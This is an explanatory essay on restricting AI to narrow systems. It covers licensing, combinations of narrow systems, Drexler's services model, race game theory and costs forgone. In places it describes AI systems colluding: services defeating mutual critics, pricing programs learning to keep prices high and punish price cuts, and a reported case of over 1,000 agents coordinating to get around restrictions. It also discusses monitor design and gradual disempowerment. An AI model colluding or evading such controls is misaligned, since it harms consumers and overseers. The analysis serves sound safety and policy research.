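| Question | Haul-truck controller | Protein-design model |
|---|---|---|
| Does a general-purpose model perform any step? | No, if it began with random weights and learned only from driving data | Not in the model itself, but yes if a chatbot operates it |
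| What is the worst that a malicious user could do? | Kill people at the mine | Help to make a biological weapon |
| What else would that user need? | Access to the mine's control system | Expertise, a laboratory and materials |
| What is the worst likely accident? | A fatal collision | A harmful protein that escapes notice in laboratory tests |
| Has a team searched for failures since the last change? | It should test unusual obstacles, weather and faulty sensors | It should test for dangerous abilities, including after further training |
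| Who can stop it? | The controller, and a separate stop circuit | The developer, unless the weights are public |
| What happens to its output? | The truck acts at once, inside a closed area | A biologist decides what to make, unless an automated laboratory does |
| Would better performance make it more dangerous? | Usually not | Possibly, if it became better at designing harmful proteins |

Relins and Birks would go further on the first question and treat a whole system as general if a general model performs any step in it. This makes sense for the protein-design model, because a chatbot could supply some of the expertise a malicious user lacks.

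The truck controller could kill several people, which is a good reason for fences, stop commands and inspections. But it has no plausible way to cause a global catastrophe by itself. A regulator can approve it under ordinary industrial safety rules, as long as the mine keeps it within its operating limits.

The protein-design model needs a stricter licence, even though it is just as narrow. Chan and colleagues rate protein design as a moderate risk by itself and a higher one when the user can also make DNA or when a laboratory runs automatically. The licence should therefore cover the model's users and connections as well as its weights. It should require the developer to keep the weights private, check who the users are and have a person approve each design before anyone makes it. These conditions cannot protect the public once the weights are published, so before allowing publication the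 regulator should require strong evidence that the model has no seriously dangerous ability and that further training cannot easily add one.

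## Checking what many narrow systems do together

A company can get a licence for every narrow system it uses and still run a combination of them that no regulator has examined. For example, one system plans, one writes programs, one buys supplies and one moves machines. Each is limited, but once the company connects them, they can carry out a project from start to finish.

### From ore body to copper tube

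Suppose a company mines copper and turns it into plumbing tube. It uses seven narrow systems, and at first a person makes a decision at every stage.

| System | What it produces | Decision left to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Ore model | An estimate of the copper in each block of rock | A geologist accepts the estimate |
| Mine planner | A list of blocks to dig this week | The mine manager approves the list |
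| Dispatcher | Routes for the trucks | A controller opens new roads |
| Plant controller | Copper metal from crushed rock | An operator sets the daily target |
| Program writer | Control programs for the tube machines | An engineer tests each program |
| Sales system | Prices and accepted orders | A sales manager sets the prices |
| Buyer | Orders for fuel, chemicals and parts | A purchasing officer signs each order |

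Over two years the company drops these decisions one by one, because people hardly ever change anything. Once it drops the last one, the purchasing officer's signature, nobody decides what the company digs, makes or buys. A builder's order for an unusual size of tube now leads to a new machine program, a new digging plan and a delivery of chemicals. The machines still have supervisors, since controllers watch the trucks and can stop them.

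The combination also gets around the ban on self-modification. The program writer cannot alter itself, but it replaces the programs in the tube machines, so the company's software rewrites part of itself even though no single system does. The rule that a named person must test each new version would prevent this, as long as the engineer's test remains in place.

Harm can arise without any part failing. Suppose the planner must deliver 100 tonnes of copper a day and the ore drops from 1% copper to 0.8%. The mine must then process 12,500 tonnes of rock a day instead of 10,000, which produces about 25% more waste. The waste goes behind a dam designed for the old rate. Every system stays within its limits, because none of them takes the dam's height as an input.

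### Drexler's services model

Drexler makes the fullest case that collections of narrow systems can be safe. His argument about AI development without self-modification is part of a larger model called comprehensive AI services. In this model, general intelligence is the range of tasks that many bounded services can perform together, including developing new services, rather than a property of any one system.

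To send each task to the right service, Drexler suggests describing tasks and services as lists of numbers, arranged so that similar ones lie close together, and matching each task to the nearest service. Online shops already match searches to products this way. If no service is close enough, a development service builds a new one. A request for a new machine might pass through one service that turns a conversation into a specification, several that propose designs, and others that simulate and score them. A person could then choose a design.

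Drexler thinks many narrow services are safer than one general agent, partly because separate parts are easier to test. Another reason is that a service with a fixed job, deadline and budget gains nothing from gathering resources or resisting shutdown, and training it to be efficient tends to remove such behaviour. Users can also have some services criticise what others propose.

That last safeguard fails if the services collude, and Bengio and colleagues warned that narrow systems might. Drexler replies that collusion is hard to sustain among many different systems that each make a single decision with limited information, because one honest critic can expose the rest. It is easiest among a few similar systems that interact repeatedly and can see each other's actions. Drexler concedes that connected services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and that people could deliberately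 use them to build dangerous agents.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler, presented the main objection as a dilemma in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). More powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. Many tasks are also hard to divide. To write the critique, for example, Ngo had to keep revising an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and it is unclear how separate services would share that work. If many services need the same abilities, it is also more efficient to build those abilities once.

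Ngo also doubts that people would stay involved. A chief executive who cannot improve on one AI's strategy, or on another AI's execution of it, has no reason to be there. The service that combines all the others must also understand the world broadly and plan far ahead, so it may be the kind of agent that the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

On chief executives, Drexler argues that strategy rarely needs a decision within seconds, that a system able to make excellent decisions can offer excellent options instead, and that leaders will want to keep their authority. His later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, answers the point about the combining service by dividing its job. Competing models draft plans, people choose among them with advice from AI critics, specialised systems carry out limited tasks, and monitors report problems. Organisations already divide work this way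 to reach the Moon, though no one person understands all of it.

This is a good answer for large decisions, but the copper company lost control through small ones. When its purchasing officer stopped signing for chemicals, no leader gave up any authority that seemed worth keeping. Events since 2019 also support Ngo's argument about cost, because developers now mostly train one large general model and adapt it to many jobs. Services built from the same model are less diverse than Drexler's defence against collusion requires. In July 2026, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents coordinated to get around restrictions, which is a warning against relying on that defence.

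### A patchwork of lesser agents

The Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) treats Drexler's picture as a warning. It defines AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do, and argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is an AGI on its own.

The paper's example is a financial report that none of four agents could produce alone. Agent A divides up the job. Agent B searches for news and company filings, agent C extracts the revenue and income figures, and agent D writes and runs code to find trends. Agent A then combines the results.

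Economic incentives favor this change, because a cheap specialist is good enough for most jobs and shared communication standards let agents find and hire each other. The change could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduces a better coordinating agent. Tomašev and colleagues think it could even happen without a coordinator. People might also be part of the patchwork, doing physical jobs for a group of agents that sets its own objectives.

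A group of narrow agents could develop broad abilities, and people might not notice because each agent would still pass its own tests. The paper suggests watching for groups that routinely solve problems in many fields that none of their members can solve, and for clusters of agents that start communicating constantly.

It proposes four layers of safeguards:

- The market in which agents trade should have controlled links to the outside world, identities that tie each agent to a legal owner, deposits that misbehaving agents forfeit, and automatic halts.
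- Each agent should meet minimum standards before entry, including a reliable way to stop it and any work it has passed to others.
- Monitors should look for dangerous groups, using triggers that they keep secret so that agents cannot stay just below them.
- Outside the market, the law should hold a group of agents liable as it does a company, and insurers should charge more for riskier agents.

Many of these measures do not exist yet. Tomašev and colleagues admit that agents could produce more than human checkers can review, and that anyone who seized the central controls could use them against everyone else. Still, they think a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because outsiders can record messages between agents more easily than they can read one network's reasoning.

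The patchwork is a weaker objection to the plain restriction than it first appears, because agents that search, read filings and write code are usually general models in specialised jobs, which the restriction would ban. A truck controller cannot delegate a task to a tube machine. Engineers have to build each connection between truly narrow systems, so a regulator can inspect those connections.

### Pricing programs that keep prices high

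Simple programs can still affect each other without being connected. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues had two pricing programs compete repeatedly in a simulated market. Each program sold a product that cost 1 to make and chose among 15 prices, learning by trial and error which was most profitable given what both had charged in the previous round. The programs could not exchange messages, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate.

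Ordinary competition would have produced a price of about 1.47, and a monopoly about 1.92. The researchers measured collusion as

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

where π is the programs' average profit, π_N the profit under competition and π_M the profit under monopoly. Competition gives 0 and perfect collusion gives 1. The two programs reached about 0.85. With three sellers the figure was 0.64, and with four it was 0.56.

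The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. The other program then lowered its price too, and both returned to the high price over the next several rounds. Human cartels punish cheating in the same way, and the programs had learned this behavior on their own.

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this in a market that never changed. John Asker and colleagues later found that programs which also learned from prices they had not tried ended up with prices much closer to competitive levels, so the result depends on the design. But there is some evidence from real markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software.

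Language models learn faster. In 2024 Sara Fish and colleagues had copies of GPT-4 set prices in a similar simulated market. They told the models to seek long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Within 300 rounds the models were charging well above the competitive price. When reminded that lower prices increase sales, they charged less, but still above the competitive price.

These results fit Drexler's list, because a few similar sellers met repeatedly and could see each other's prices. Unfortunately, many ordinary markets have the same features.

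### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010 an American fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to a joint report by two American regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, the program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and passed them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

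A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and fast traders resell each of the program's contracts five times. Every contract it sells then adds six to the total volume V:

V = 10,000 + 6 × 0.09V

V therefore settles at about 21,700, and the program sells about 1,960 contracts a minute. With no reselling, it would sell about 990.

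The contracts lost more than 5% in under five minutes. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then paused trading in them for five seconds, and their price began to recover. By then the disorder had spread to individual shares, where most of the extreme trades came after the pause. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% different from those minutes earlier, some at a penny. Researchers still dispute the causes, and American prosecutors later blamed a London trader's fake orders for part of the fall. But the crash could happen without a malfunction in either the fund's program or the fast traders. The pause worked for the contracts because one exchange could stop all trading in them at once, but it did not cover the shares.

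### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a process slower than a market crash, which they call gradual disempowerment. A market can recover within the hour, but this process might be permanent. Governments and companies currently need people as workers and taxpayers, which gives them a reason to care what people want. That reason weakens if AI replaces human work. For example, a state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. If AI also gives the state more influence over culture, citizens will find it harder to organise against this loss of representation. All of this could happen even if each system did exactly what its owner intended, so making individual systems obedient would not be enough to prevent it.

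*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts, which it says all assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is open to doubt, since chip factories and power grids depend on a stable society, and millions of people losing their livelihoods might protest.

Another objection is harder to answer. A LessWrong commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigible AI, roughly AI that helps people notice and correct its mistakes, would solve this problem. People would still have their votes and legal rights, and their AI systems could warn them in time to use both. But companies and governments will run most of these systems, and may not want them to pass on such warnings.

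The plain restriction would ban the general advisers that could give the warning, but it would also leave people most of the work that needs language and judgement. Gradual disempowerment therefore seems much less likely under the restriction, though a region that depends on mining could still lose its bargaining power.

### Licensing the combination

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a gap between checking each agent and showing that the whole system is safe. Testing every combination cannot close this gap. The copper company's seven systems form 120 groups of two or more, and an eighth system would raise that to 247. But the seven systems have only 42 possible one-way connections, which an inspector can check.

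A regulator should therefore license the whole operation as well as each system in it. The company would submit a map showing which systems can send data or commands to which others, and any connection missing from the map would be illegal. Inspectors would test the connected systems together on tasks that none can do alone. They would also look for quantities that the systems affect but none of them measures, such as the height of the waste dam. The operation should also have a single command that stops everything that can be stopped safely.

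The licence should also list the decisions that people must make, and removing one from the list should require a new application. In the copper company, the most important are the digging plan, the test of each new program and any purchase that adds new equipment. Inspectors should check how often people reject what the systems propose, as with dispatchers who approve a model's routes.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that higher-risk sectors may need to test agents in a sealed environment first. The copper company could run all seven systems together in a simulated mine where ore quality falls and a supplier fails to deliver.

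These checks would miss two companies whose pricing programs respond to each other, because neither company's map would show a connection. Catching this takes a market authority that can see everyone's prices and halt trading, as the futures exchange could in 2010. No licence could prevent gradual disempowerment, since every operation in the country could pass inspection while people's influence shrank. Legislatures would have to decide which powers, such as setting budgets or judging criminal cases, stay with people even if machines would use them better.

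## Counting the cost and the pressure to abandon the restriction

Licences and inspections will last only while people accept what they must give up to keep them. Keep The Future Human argues that people would give up little, because AI tools can provide "(almost) everything humanity wants" without AGI. But those tools include some general systems, which a restriction to narrow systems would ban. Supporters of that restriction must therefore defend the harder claim that truck controllers, protein predictors and other narrow systems are enough.

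### What narrow systems already deliver

Narrow AI appears to work well in heavy industry. The mining company Rio Tinto estimated that each of its driverless trucks operated about 700 hours more in 2017 than a truck with a driver, and that loading and hauling cost about 15% less. Broader abilities, such as writing reports, would not help these trucks move more ore.

Some of the gains in science are larger. Laboratories worked out the shapes of roughly 200,000 proteins in 50 years, often spending months on one. AlphaFold's public database has offered predictions for more than 200 million since 2022, though their quality varies. In 2023 Rémi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind described GraphCast, a weather model trained only on past weather data. It beat the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip.

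Work on trucks, proteins and weather has plentiful data and results that people can check. Much office and research work has neither, and general models now do a lot of it. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with activity from coding agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, has more than doubled since late 2025.

Specialised AI systems can lose their lead to general ones, as happened in mathematics. In 2024 two specialised systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, but people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, general models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six new problems in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. In 2026 general models proved conjectures that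 had been open for many years. A country that kept to narrow systems would have given up most of this work, at least for now.

### Specialists and generalists on the same task

*Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* (Haupt, Weiß and colleagues, 2026) compared narrow and general systems on wrist X-rays from 1,000 children, half of whom had a fracture. A small network trained on such images was right about 82% of the time. Three general models scored between 50% and 55%, where guessing would have scored 50%. One of them, GPT-4o, reported fractures in 428 of the 500 children who had none.

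Those general models date from 2024 and had no special training for the task. The result also depends on the X-rays. *Benchmarking Gemini 1.5 Pro in Pediatric Emergency Radiology* tested one of the same models on children with more obvious fractures, and the model found 90.2% of the fractures. General models are also improving, so the small network's lead may shrink. According to *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 45% on that exam, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025, scored 70%.

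Google's MedGemma is a general model with extra medical training. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared MedGemma with much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are the percentages of correct answers for the MedGemma versions with 27 billion weights.

| Task | MedGemma | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Grading photographs of the retina | 75.3 | 27.7 |
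| Classifying tissue samples | 71.6 | 42.7 |
| Identifying skin conditions | 71.7 | 81.0 |
| Answering medical exam questions | 86.2 | 93.9 |
| Answering harder questions for specialists | 25.7 | 43.1 |

The smallest MedGemma also cost about 500 times less to run than the most expensive model in the comparison. Its makers recommend it to users who need a model that never changes, runs offline or costs little, all of which matter in a mine or a hospital.

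Other comparisons also favour specialists on some tasks and general models on others. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialists often did better on the types of image they had trained on, while general models did better on rare types. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test of reasoning about experiments, 24 general models averaged 37.3% and four science models averaged 25.0%, although differences in model size may explain part of the gap. Specialists do best when the inputs are predictable, the details are fine and the possible answers are few.

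Supporters of the restriction cannot count every success of specialist models in its favor. MedGemma kept nearly all the general abilities of the model it came from, so the restriction would ban it. The same is true of most small language models that companies sell as specialists. *Exstill* (2026) cites an estimate that a model with 7 billion weights is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion, but that saving comes from the model's smaller size, which does not make it narrow.

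The wrist network and the vision models in *Multimodality as Supervision* (2026) are fairer examples of what the restriction would allow. The vision models learned from data collected in the one place where they would work. They could outperform models trained on images from across the internet, and a smaller network did well while running four times as fast. But each new site needs its own training run, which suits a factory that will use the same cameras for ten years better than a cleaning company that sends robots to a different building every day.

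### Why tools tend to become agents

Companies will keep using narrow systems where they are cheaper or better, whether or not a law requires it. Keeping people in charge of those systems is harder. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will outcompete AI that only advises, because agents are more valuable and better at learning.

Agents are more valuable because they do not wait for a supervisor. Suppose a decision takes ten minutes, five for the computer and five for the person who checks it. However fast the computer becomes, the decision will still take at least five minutes with the check. Dropping the check at the start would only halve the time, but once the computer needs just three seconds, dropping it makes the decision about 100 times as fast. As the AI gets better, its owner therefore gains more by removing the person.

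The person may also stop contributing anything. Branwen describes chess contests in which people played with computers' help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided the games.

Agents learn better because they can choose their own data and decide how much computation to spend on each part of a problem. Suppose a mine wants to find the hardness at which ore jams its crusher, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. If it tests samples in no particular order, it may need about a thousand tests to get an answer to the nearest unit. A system that chooses each test can start at 500, halve the range with each test, and finish in ten. Branwen's practical example is AlphaGo, which reached professional strength by studying human games and became superhuman by playing against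 itself. Branwen adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool at any task.

The argument about learning is a serious objection to banning autonomy but a weak one to banning generality. AlphaGo chose its own moves, though it could only play Go. Developers can similarly let a truck controller explore a simulated mine, then lock its weights before it drives a real truck.

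The argument about speed is harder to answer. It matters little for steering and braking, which trucks already do without approval, but it applies directly to the orders and digging plans that managers are supposed to sign. Programmers already tend to require approval less often as they gain experience with an AI agent. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports Anthropic's finding that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without approval about 20% of the time, while those who had used it for 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupted the agent more often, so they had not stopped supervising it altogether.

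### Buyers who prefer predictable systems

Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow the change. Many buyers also care more about reliability than speed. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 agents that were in use or on trial. About 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 66% could take minutes or longer to respond. Their builders had deliberately given up some capability to keep control.

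That survey is a year old and drew heavily on the researchers' own contacts, and agents can now work alone for much longer. Pan and colleagues also found that 17 of the 20 teams they interviewed had built their agents on leading companies' closed general models. These teams wanted a general model under close control, which the restriction would not allow.

Liability could change which system companies prefer. Suppose an agent saves a company $1 million a year compared with a narrow system, but has a 1% chance each year of causing $200 million in damage. If the company must pay for all the damage, the expected cost is $2 million a year and the narrow system is the better choice. But a company worth only $50 million can lose no more than that, so its expected cost falls to $500,000 a year and the agent becomes the better choice. A law requiring insurance for the full $200 million would correct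 this. It would not work for a permanent loss of control, because no insurer could pay for one.

### When rivals can hold back together

A company that keeps to narrow systems may lose customers to one that does not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) models this competition as a game in which two companies repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. In each round, both earn 1 if both are safe and 2 if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and its rival 0.6. A company therefore earns more in every round by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, but unsafe choices add to its risk of losing everything at the end of the game. If that risk can reach about 13% or more, both companies would do better over the whole game by staying safe, although each is still tempted in every round to be unsafe.

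Countries face a similar choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, including Aguirre, 2026) models two countries that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A country gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, where W is the winner's advantage. Racing improves a country's chance of winning, but a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, in which case each country suffers a loss of C. The table applies the paper's formulas to equally capable rivals when the loser gets nothing (W = 1) and there is little uncertainty about the technology (σ = 0.1).

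| First country | Second country | First country's payoff if C = 1 | If C = 3 | If C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Pauses | Races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Races | Races | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

If losing control is only as bad as winning is good (C = 1), each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both then end up with 0.28, when a joint pause would have given each 0.50. At C = 3, neither country gains by breaking a joint pause, but neither wants to pause alone, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. At C = 10, pausing is better even if the other country races. A joint pause becomes stable at a C of about 1.6, and a joint race stops being stable at about 8.9.

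Shared fear of losing control therefore makes restraint easier, and so does a smaller prize for winning. If W falls to 0.7, perhaps because the winner shares the benefits, a joint pause is stable once C reaches about 0.8. Verification can help even when fear is low. Suppose C is 1 and a country that secretly races knows its rival will start racing too as soon as the rival finds out. Immediate detection would reduce the payoff from cheating to 0.28, from 0.57. If the chance of immediate detection were above about one in four, a country would do better on average by keeping to the pause.

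A large lead creates a different problem, because persuading the leader to pause is not enough to stop the weaker country from racing. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both countries made the same choice. It would pause even against a racing rival once C reached about 1, but the weaker country would keep racing until C reached about 3.7, because racing is its only real chance of winning.

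The plain restriction is harder to sustain than the pause in this model. A country that pauses in the model loses only some of its chance of winning, while one that kept to narrow systems would also lose the general models it already uses. If that additional loss exceeded about 0.17 on the same scale, the country would break a joint pause even at C = 3.

A model can also rule out restraint by assumption. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that countries care more about their capability relative to rivals than about safety, so in its model a country that pauses alone always loses. The disagreement is about what governments fear most, and a mathematical model can't settle that.

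*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or slow down AI development at any time. The danger grows as the more advanced company moves further ahead of what safety research can handle. The companies race when the danger is low and hold back out of self-interest when it is high. In between, either racing or restraint can last. Restraint is harder if companies can hide new abilities until release, because a company that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds. Giving outside assessors access to unreleased AI models, as Anthropic did with METR, would therefore help companies trust each other as well as inform the public.

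Several heads of AI companies called for slower AI development in September 2026. The news site MeriTalk reports that President Trump dismissed warnings of catastrophe as a "HOAX" and said restrictions would benefit China. Representative Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee responsible for much technology law, called it "extremely naive" to expect China to follow an American limit. Casar answered that Chinese developers train their models on American ones, so an American pause would slow both countries. In the payoff table's terms, Trump thinks C is small, while Guthrie doubts that the other side would pause. Better inspections could answer Guthrie's objection but not Trump's.

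### Medicine and growth forgone

Opponents of the restriction have a strong objection even if every country cooperates. An essay in the magazine Persuasion, written in reply to a call for a ban on superintelligence, points out that an AI able to design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against it, or even one that worked against all such viruses. A ban would prevent the vaccine as well as the virus. The essay argues that advanced AI could also help with climate change, asteroid strikes and failures of food supply, so holding it back might deprive humanity of the tools it needs to survive.

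The restriction would still allow narrow models that design vaccines, which weakens the example. But it would rule out general systems that can read the research, propose an experiment and write the software to analyse the results. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. If general AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, and the restriction delayed this by five years, five million more people would die. The economic cost could also be large. After 20 years, an economy that grows by 3% a year is about 22% bigger than it would have been at 2%.

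Keep The Future Human calls slower medical progress "a real cost". It argues that people can lift a restriction once they know how to build general AI safely, but nobody can undo extinction or a permanent loss of control. It also says that almost everyone would still enjoy the benefits after waiting, though people who die in the meantime would not.

The strength of this reply depends on the numbers. Five million deaths are about 0.06% of the people now alive, so counting only those people, the restriction would save lives on balance if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points. The threshold is much higher for someone who expects much more from AI. About 60 million people die each year. If general AI could prevent half of those deaths and the restriction lasted 20 years, 600 million people would die who could have been saved, and the restriction would have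 to reduce the risk by about 7 percentage points to make up for them. Counting future generations would lower the threshold. Nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to settle the matter, and a small, unproven chance of extinction could be used to justify banning almost anything.

On any of these estimates, the restriction is worth the losses only if it reduces the risk. A country that adopted it alone, while its rivals kept building general agents, could lose the medicine and growth and still suffer the catastrophe.
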